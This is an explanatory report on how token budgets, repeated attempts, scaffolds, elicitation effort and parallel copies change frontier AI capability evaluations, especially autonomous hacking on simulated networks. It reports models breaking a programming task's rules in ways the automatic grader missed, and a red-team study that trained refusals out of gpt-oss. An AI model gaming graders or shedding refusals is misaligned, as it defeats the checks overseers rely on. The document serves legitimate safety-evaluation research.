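AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, provides better evidence on the size of the gain in hacking. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which would be a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. AISI notes that a change of this size could take a model across a capability threshold.

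Runs with these budgets are inexpensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost AISI about $10 on average, and the most expensive run cost less than $60. The cost of testing comes from running many tasks several times each.

HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens don't help, since every model reached its plateau within the usual 16,000. AISI suggests that extra compute is most useful where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A model that gives medical advice can't check its advice this way. This supports the earlier suggestion that token counts matter less for a threshold about advising a novice in a laboratory, but only weakly, because conversations about health are quite different from planning a weapon.

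### Why a fixed budget can understate newer models more

Newer models could be better because they solve harder tasks, because they solve the same tasks more often, or because they need fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured all three. They counted a task as solvable by a model only if at least two attempts succeeded, so that a single lucky success would not count.

The fitted trend in the share of tasks within reach rises by 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest on the hacking challenges, and by 63 points on FrontierMath. Newer models also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve, on every benchmark except HealthBench. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking challenges, but the number needed did not change significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

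Newer models can therefore do easy tasks with fewer tokens, but they also gain more from a large budget because they can finish hard tasks that take many tokens. Suppose an older model's success rate levels off at 20% after 2 million tokens, while a newer model reaches 30% at that budget and 70% at 50 million. A test with a 2-million-token limit would show an improvement of 10 points, while a test with a 50-million-token limit would show 50. The hacking results follow this pattern closely. Ranking the ten models by how steeply their curves rise gives almost the same order as ranking them by release date.

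AISI has also expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The growth trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

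This is because longer tasks use more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An older model would have failed these anyway, so the limit barely lowers its score.

The 14-hour figure is rough. The longest task in the set took 12 hours, and only six took 8 hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models at the time succeeded at nearly every task, so AISI said it couldn't calculate their time horizons.

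In one case from the same data, a small budget barely understated what the models could do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A fixed budget understates a newer model's capability on tasks near the edge of its ability, but once a model is good enough at a task, a small budget may be enough. To keep a test informative, a developer has to use harder tasks as well as a larger budget.

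### Repeated attempts and pass@k

A larger budget can also pay for more attempts. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If a model succeeds once in fifty tries on average, fifty attempts give it a 64% chance of at least one success, and 149 attempts give it a 95% chance.

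Attempts are independent when the result of one doesn't change another's chance of success. Separate runs in a test environment that resets each time are close to independent. Attempts on a real company's network often aren't, because a failed break-in may alert the defenders, who then block the next one.

The formula also applies to only one task at a time. Suppose a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. Its average success rate is 10%, and putting that average into the formula gives a 65% success rate after ten attempts at each task. But the model would still solve only one task in ten, however often it tried. To extrapolate from a benchmark score, one has to know how the successes are spread across the tasks.

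For this reason McFadyen and colleagues calculate pass@k separately for each task. If a model made n attempts and c of them succeeded, their estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With ten attempts and k = 10 there is only one such group, so the estimate just records whether any attempt worked.

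Extra attempts are useful only to someone who can recognise a success. If an attacker asks a model for a hundred exploits, she can try each one and keep whichever works. If she asks for a hundred answers to a question in ancient history, one of them may be right, but she has to know which. If she picks one at random, her probability of being right is still p.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its success rate by 25 percentage points when it learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where a checker already exists, such as a program that verifies a proof. Many parts of a cyberattack have such a checker.

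An unreliable checker can inflate results more as the number of attempts grows. If it wrongly accepts a failed attempt with probability q, then N failed attempts produce at least one false success with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>. In a check against two stronger judges, the AI judge for Humanity's Last Exam accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. That error rate would inflate the results by at most 0.5% over ten attempts and 4.9% over a hundred. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a hundred failed attempts would yield at least one false success 63% of the time.

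Irregular proposes combining attempts and budget in one number, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in fifty works, a success costs $500 on average. AISI and Irregular found that on hard challenges this cost first falls as the budget per attempt grows, because very short runs almost never succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

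### One long attempt or ten shorter ones

A tester with a fixed total budget B has to choose between one long attempt and several shorter ones. If p(B) is the probability that a single attempt succeeds with B tokens, then splitting the budget among k independent attempts gives

1 − (1 − p(B/k))<sup>k</sup>

Suppose one long attempt at a task succeeds 60% of the time. Ten attempts, each with a tenth of the tokens, are more likely to produce at least one success if each succeeds more than about 9% of the time. But if the task can't be done with a tenth of the tokens, all ten will fail.

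McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on the five main benchmarks, averaging over the six models. The last column gives the total budget at which ten short attempts began to do better than one long one.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Ten overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
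| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, a short attempt is long enough to produce a complete answer, so ten short attempts soon do better than one long one. The other three benchmarks require the model to build something over many steps. If a threshold specified only a total of 5 million tokens, scores on Humanity's Last Exam could differ by 19 points depending on how the tester divided the tokens among attempts.

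The gain on HealthBench is probably overstated. The AI judge's scores often differed from those of stronger judges, by about 0.24 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A task counts as solved if any of ten answers scores well, so errors in the model's favour raise the result. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that is true of an average, not of this measure.

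On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. This is probably because newer models make better use of a long attempt, so they lose more when it is cut short. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence by itself because it rests on twelve problems. The study didn't make this comparison for hacking, where it would be most directly relevant to thresholds.

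Long attempts also have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agents on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and compared the quality of their solutions using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Every agent kept improving as its budget grew. The paper compares this with keeping the best of several independent attempts, which gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens. This is because if one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, the odds are ten to one that the side with ten has the best attempt, and those odds correspond to a 400-point Elo difference.

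A single long session eventually gained less from each successive tenfold increase in inference budget. At that stage, starting again can be better than continuing. All of these comparisons assume separate attempts, and copies that share their findings may behave differently.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

Long attempts matter most when the steps of a task depend on each other. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, from exploring the network to taking full control of it.

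In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of the range. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

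A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems, and did so in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

No model has finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's later analysis. A tester with a limit of 10 million tokens, which is high by ordinary standards, would have recorded no complete attacks by any of these models. The success rates are for single attempts, so an attacker who can try several times has a better chance. If a model finishes three times in ten, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one complete attack, using at most 300 million tokens.

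Even here, more tokens don't always keep helping. McFadyen and colleagues found that average progress by the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high score but short of all 32 steps. The networks were also small and weakly defended, with nobody watching for intruders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm.

AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

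GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The 50-million-token limit AISI had used for its hacking challenges would have stopped at least half of those runs before they succeeded. A one-day time limit would likewise have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs, since its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

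In this test, a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and no security team responded to the attack. Without these advantages, the success rate might have been lower and the runs might have needed more tokens.

### Unsolved mathematics problems

Hacking tests on artificial networks leave some doubt about whether the task was as hard as its designers intended. Unsolved mathematics problems avoid this doubt, and a computer can check the solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes a benchmark of 68 such problems in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The problems are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were unsolved in August 2026.

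In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set out to test every model on the same problems, with the same budget and no human help. Each problem is a statement that the model has to prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can verify. In the official run, each model has one attempt per problem and may spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems under these rules, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the scaffold. The model solved five problems across all attempts, including the official ones.

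| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in the official run and on every further attempt, so extra attempts added nothing there. Each solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded. Repeating the official run many times might not have found these solutions. But Epoch AI changed the scaffold as well as the budget, so the extra solutions can't be credited to the budget alone. Epoch AI doesn't count the further attempts towards GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score, which remains 3%.

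The official run cost roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. Most of that money went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems the model never solved.

Those failures don't prove that the model couldn't solve the remaining problems, because Epoch AI tried most of them between two and five times. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of three on average will still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

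*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. To compare that result with GPT-6 Astra's score, we would need to know how much OpenAI spent on each problem and how many attempts it made.

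## How much does elicitation effort change the result?

Extra elicitation can raise a score by less than one percentage point or by as much as eighty. The gain depends less on the amount of effort than on whether it removes what was limiting the model's performance.

The largest measured difference is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), gives scores of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

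The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal setup, in which the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. The table gives the results at every setting, from the least reasoning to the most, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

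| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
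| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

At the same reasoning setting, scores were between 36 and 81 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Changing the reasoning setting moved scores by 45 points with the Standard harness but only about three with the Provider Adapter. A tester who had used only the Standard harness might have concluded that the model needed a lot of reasoning to play these games well.

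The Provider Adapter, the better scaffold, was also cheaper at every setting. With a limit of $20,000 per run, GPT-6 Astra could have completed the benchmark at four of the six settings with the Provider Adapter and at none with the Standard harness. A threshold that stated only the budget would therefore not determine whether the model could complete the benchmark.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in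 showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's later results with GPT-6 Astra support its explanation.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. About 37 points of the apparent improvement therefore came from changing the scaffold and the reasoning setting.

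### Kinds of effort and their units

People can improve more than the scaffold. The table gives a natural unit for each kind of elicitation effort and something important that the unit doesn't measure.

| Kind of effort | Example | Unit | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and scaffold design | keeping a model's reasoning between steps | person-weeks | the team's skill and knowledge of the model |
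| Tools | a web browser or a program for analysing software | a list of tools and permissions | how well the model uses them |
| Removing refusals | training that rewards answers to unsafe requests | the share of requests the model still refuses | any damage to its other abilities |
| Fine-tuning | further training on hacking exercises | computing cost and number of examples | the quality of the examples |
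| Expert guidance | hints from a security specialist | hours of the expert's time | how good the expert is |

Computing cost is about as easy to count as tokens. Refusals are also easy to specify, because a tester can require almost no refusals without saying how much work that should take. Only the entries that depend on people are hard to specify.

Elicitation effort could be measured in money, as in Anthropic's first policy, which limited elicitation to 1% of training cost, but spending is a poor guide to how much results improve. For example, OpenAI changed the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold using features it already offered to customers. A team that didn't know about those features could have spent months improving its prompts instead.

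### What a failed test shows

As with a token budget, a failed test shows only that the elicitation effort used wasn't enough. An attacker might work harder or have a better idea. A successful test is more informative, because anyone who can reproduce the setup can expect a similar result.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game with OpenAI's changes to the official scaffold. No leading model had got beyond the first level with the unmodified scaffold, which had looked like strong evidence that the game was too hard for them.

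High scores need checking as well. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic reports using a scaffold that repeatedly encouraged the model to consider whether it could do more. On two versions of a programming task, this often led models to break the task's rules in ways the automatic grader didn't catch. The scores then reflected both the models' skill and their willingness to ignore instructions, so Anthropic stopped treating those versions as reliable.

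### Measured gains since 2023

The idea that cheap improvements to a finished model can matter a lot is several years old. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating training data. They compared them by asking how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. If P(C) is the performance of a model trained with compute C, and P*(C) is its performance after the improvement, then the "compute-equivalent gain" is the number g for which

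P(gC) = P*(C)

If a better prompt makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Most improvements in the review had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

Davidson and colleagues drew on published results and ran no experiments. Different improvements helped with different tasks, so two fivefold gains don't necessarily combine into a 25-fold gain. AISI still cites the five- to twentyfold range, but it may not apply to current models, because developers now train models to reason and use tools before releasing them, which leaves testers fewer easy gains.

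More recent comparisons test the same model with different elicitation. The last three rows of this table come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports Anthropic's tests of its own models and a competitor's.

| Model and test | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 (max reasoning) | provider's context management | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | kept reasoning, summarised history | 13.3% | 38.3% |
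| GPT-5.2-Codex, command-line tasks | OpenAI's own scaffold | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software repairs | more detailed prompt | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, speeding up code | experimental scaffold | 190× | 427× |

The prompt in the fourth row told the model to use its tools more than a hundred times, write its own tests and study the existing code closely. This prompt added only 0.6 points, perhaps because the model already worked that way.

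The last row is the most relevant to capability thresholds. Anthropic used the task to judge whether a model could automate AI research, and estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Claude Opus 4.6 fell just short of 200-fold with the standard scaffold but exceeded 300-fold with the experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the result more than the model itself was.

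Some of that difference may be chance. Both figures are the best of repeated attempts, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 reached 252× with the standard scaffold, well above the 190× that Claude Opus 4.6 reached with it. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 with the experimental scaffold did slightly better than the later and more capable Claude Mythos Preview with the standard one (399×).

Scaffolds don't affect every kind of result this much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an experiment by Gringras, with 62,808 runs of six models, in which scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores when the evaluation format stayed the same. The experiment measured how safely models behave rather than what they can do, which is the concern of a capability threshold. It still gives a reason to keep the format fixed when comparing scaffolds, because the effect of a format change could be mistaken for that of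 a better scaffold.

### A stated attacker

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, it assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model of the same quality from scratch.

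Wallace and colleagues then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges and kept a harder, professional set for the final test.

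The elicitation effort produced large gains in some biology tests. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained model exceeded an expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

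Scores on the professional cybersecurity challenges rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. The retrained model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases. It failed mainly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too early, and training on hacking exercises did little to fix those weaknesses.

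They also tried training on a stronger model's successful runs and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

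OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either area, even after this training. Because the assumptions are public, outsiders can identify where they might be too weak. A seven-figure budget could mean $1 million or nearly $10 million, and a government could spend more than either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, that their data contained no real unknown flaws, and that other researchers had improved results by letting a model delegate work to other agents.

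A critic can therefore argue that the attacker would have more money or build a better scaffold, which is much more specific than disputing whether the model "can" help with an attack. The cybersecurity results suggest that spending more on the same kind of fine-tuning would have changed little. A better scaffold might have changed more, since the model's main weaknesses were in managing long tasks.

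### Three months of scaffolding

Anthropic stated effort differently, by asking its staff what a model might do after further work. Its threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Most of its automated tests could no longer rule out this ability, so it relied increasingly on surveys. The table gives the first answers to each survey.

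| Model | People surveyed | Scaffolding work allowed | Said it could already replace the researcher | Said it might after that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | none stated | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | three months | 2 | 3 (likely) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | three months | 1 | 4 (50% chance) |

The people in the first survey were mostly heavy users, and each spent more than two hours testing Claude Opus 4.5 on their own work. Most said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, the scaffold they used for programming. Anthropic inferred that the scaffold contributed more to their productivity than the model did.

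Among the 16 people asked about Claude Opus 4.6, allowing three months of improvements raised the number of positive answers from two to five. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its final count was 0 of 16, which was its main evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold.

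METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this count was inaccurate, because one of the five never answered the question directly. METR had several other objections:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have chosen it, as would someone who thought there was no chance at all.
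- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could push the result in one direction. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it received only summaries of the conversations.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached the threshold.
- METR doubted that staff could judge the upper limits of elicitation, especially for a model they had not used for long.

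METR agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research.

"Three months" also left the amount of work unclear. It means about 13 person-weeks for one engineer and about 260 for a team of twenty. METR says the question referred to modest improvements in scaffolding and tools, which suggests a smaller effort, but people could interpret "modest" differently. Nobody had done the work yet, so the answers were forecasts.

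In a survey reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, five of 18 people gave a positive answer, compared with five of 16 for the weaker Claude Opus 4.6. A survey this small could easily miss a real improvement between models. Anthropic also reports that it did not follow up with respondents, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

Anthropic based its decision about Mythos Preview mainly on daily use, and gave examples of mistakes that a competent researcher would be unlikely to make. In one, the model gave two contradictory explanations of how some of Anthropic's own software worked, when a single test would have settled the question. Several full-time employees had spent months trying to reduce such failures, and Anthropic did not believe that better elicitation would generally remove them. The results of that work are more useful evidence than a forecast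 of what more effort might achieve, but they would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had published how often the failures occurred before and after it.

### Can a protocol state the effort?

Person-weeks don't account for skill. Suppose one team raises a model's success rate to 70% in a week, while another reaches 40% after a month. If a threshold were set at a 50% success rate and assumed four person-weeks of effort, whether the model crossed it would depend on which team did the work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

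A protocol can still describe the effort in enough detail for others to judge it, including the team's experience, the time it had, its computing budget and the methods it tried. AISI's protocol asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test answers out of the material they use for development. They also report methods that didn't work, which helps readers judge whether a low score followed a serious attempt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 75% for tying elicitation to attackers' resources, but wanted details such as the compute the developer used for fine-tuning.

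The protocol can also require a check on whether further effort still raises the score. A team could work in three-week rounds and test the model after each round on tasks the team had not used during development. If the scores were 41%, 52%, 55% and 55.5%, more work of the same kind would probably add little. If they were 41%, 52% and 63%, the team would have no good reason to stop and conclude that the model was below a 70% threshold.

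A plateau may show only that the team has run out of ideas. People who spent months refining prompts for the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold might have seen their scores level off far below what the model could achieve with its earlier reasoning available. A second team that hasn't seen the first team's work would help to detect this. If the second team quickly raises the score, the plateau reflected the first team's limits. AISI has sought outside ideas in a similar way, inviting individuals and organisations to offer scaffolds for its tests (Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*).

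A complete public record of successful elicitation could also guide an attacker, so Wallace and colleagues gave only a general account of their training. A developer could publish its elicitation team's size, time, budget and broad methods, and give the full record to an outside reviewer.

Time is a harder constraint, because a protocol that requires three months of scaffolding work would delay a release by up to three months unless the team could start on an earlier version of the model. A developer that won't wait has to forecast what the work would achieve, as Anthropic's staff did. If the forecast is too low, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. A developer can't do that with an open-weight model like gpt-oss, because other people already have copies of the weights.

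## What changes when many copies run at once?

Running more copies of a model increases the work it does in a day and may let the copies divide a job too big for any one of them. It can also make attacks more harmful, because defenders have to deal with many attacks at once. A test of one copy can miss these effects.

### What a test of one copy can miss

The gain in volume is the easiest to calculate. Suppose one copy takes six hours per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time. It averages one success a day, so 10,000 copies average 10,000 a day if there are enough separate jobs. The test score is 25% in both cases. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement depends on volume as well as score.

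It is harder to predict what copies can do by sharing one large job, because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in parallel computing, gives an upper limit. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N copies share the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of a job can't be split among copies, a job that takes one copy 1,000 hours takes 100 copies about 60 hours, and no number of copies can finish it in less than 50. The 100 copies could therefore pass a test with a 72-hour limit that a single copy would fail.

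A test of one copy can also overstate what many copies can do together. Copies that work together have to exchange information, and they may misunderstand each other or do the same work twice, so a hundred copies may fail at a task that one can do.

Harm can grow faster than the number of operations when defenders have limited capacity. Suppose a response team can contain 50 intrusions a day. If a model's copies cause 40, the team contains them all, but if they cause 400, 350 are still going on the next day. Running more copies also lets an attacker reach more targets before a flaw is repaired. If a software company needs ten days to repair a flaw after the first attack, and each attack takes a day, one copy reaches ten targets before the repair and a thousand copies reach 10,000.

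Neither effect appears when a single copy attacks one artificial network with nobody defending it. Operations involving many agents have already happened. METR found that hundreds took part in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How many copies can a developer run?

A rough estimate needs two figures: the tokens per second that all of a developer's chips produce together (T), and the tokens per second that one copy produces (r). The number of copies is

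N = T / r

In an invented example, a fleet of chips produces 10 million tokens a second and each copy produces 50, so the fleet runs 200,000 copies. If each success takes 100 attempts on average, the 200,000 copies together succeed as often as 2,000 copies that never fail. This assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, and that someone can tell which attempts worked.

The developer can change the number of copies without changing the amount of text they produce. The same fleet could run 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second or 100,000 copies at 100 tokens a second, and either way it would produce 864 billion tokens a day. A threshold that specified 200,000 copies but not their speed would therefore not specify how much work they do.

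T isn't fixed either, because it depends on how much earlier text each copy has to keep in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the total output of 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, all those sold by the end of 2025, if they ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, and gave every user at least 35 tokens a second. The last column of the table divides that total by 35 tokens a second, which gives an upper limit on the number of copies.

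| Text the model reads for each 1,000 tokens it writes | Output tokens per second | Most copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips can support about 40 times as many copies in the first row as in the last. For each new token, the chips must fetch a stored record of the earlier text, and a long record takes up memory and time that another copy could use. Dangerous uses that involve long agent tasks are probably closer to the last row. Coding agents, for example, routinely work with more than 100,000 tokens of earlier text, according to Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and hardware.

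Counting chips or arithmetic operations can mislead because memory matters so much. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips could support 4.6 times as much agent work in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, although their combined peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. These figures come from a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), which adds that one type of chip reached only about half its calculated output when Epoch AI checked the method against a real model. A copy count based on that calculation would be about double the real number.

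T and r also have to count the same kind of tokens. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. More than 85% of the tokens that agents used there came from cached prompts, which are text the system had already processed and stored. Dividing the agents' total token count by the speed at which one copy writes would overstate the number of copies more than sixfold.

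Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that measures agents per megawatt, the largest number of agents that a type of hardware can serve for each megawatt of electrical power. Multiplying this by the power available to a developer's chips gives the number of copies the chips can run, without counting tokens, but only for agents that work like the ones in the benchmark.

### From copies to human workers

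A number of copies is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how much work each one does. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tries to convert tokens into human work, using GPT-5 in about September 2025 as its example. It estimates that OpenAI had the hardware for around 7 million "digital workers".

Epoch AI first estimated in two ways how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, which would be enough for 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The number of ChatGPT messages, with an allowance for other software using the model, gave an estimate of about 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion. That is about 220 million tokens a second, or 4.4 million copies each producing 50 tokens a second.

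The conversion into workers was much less certain. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a human one, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

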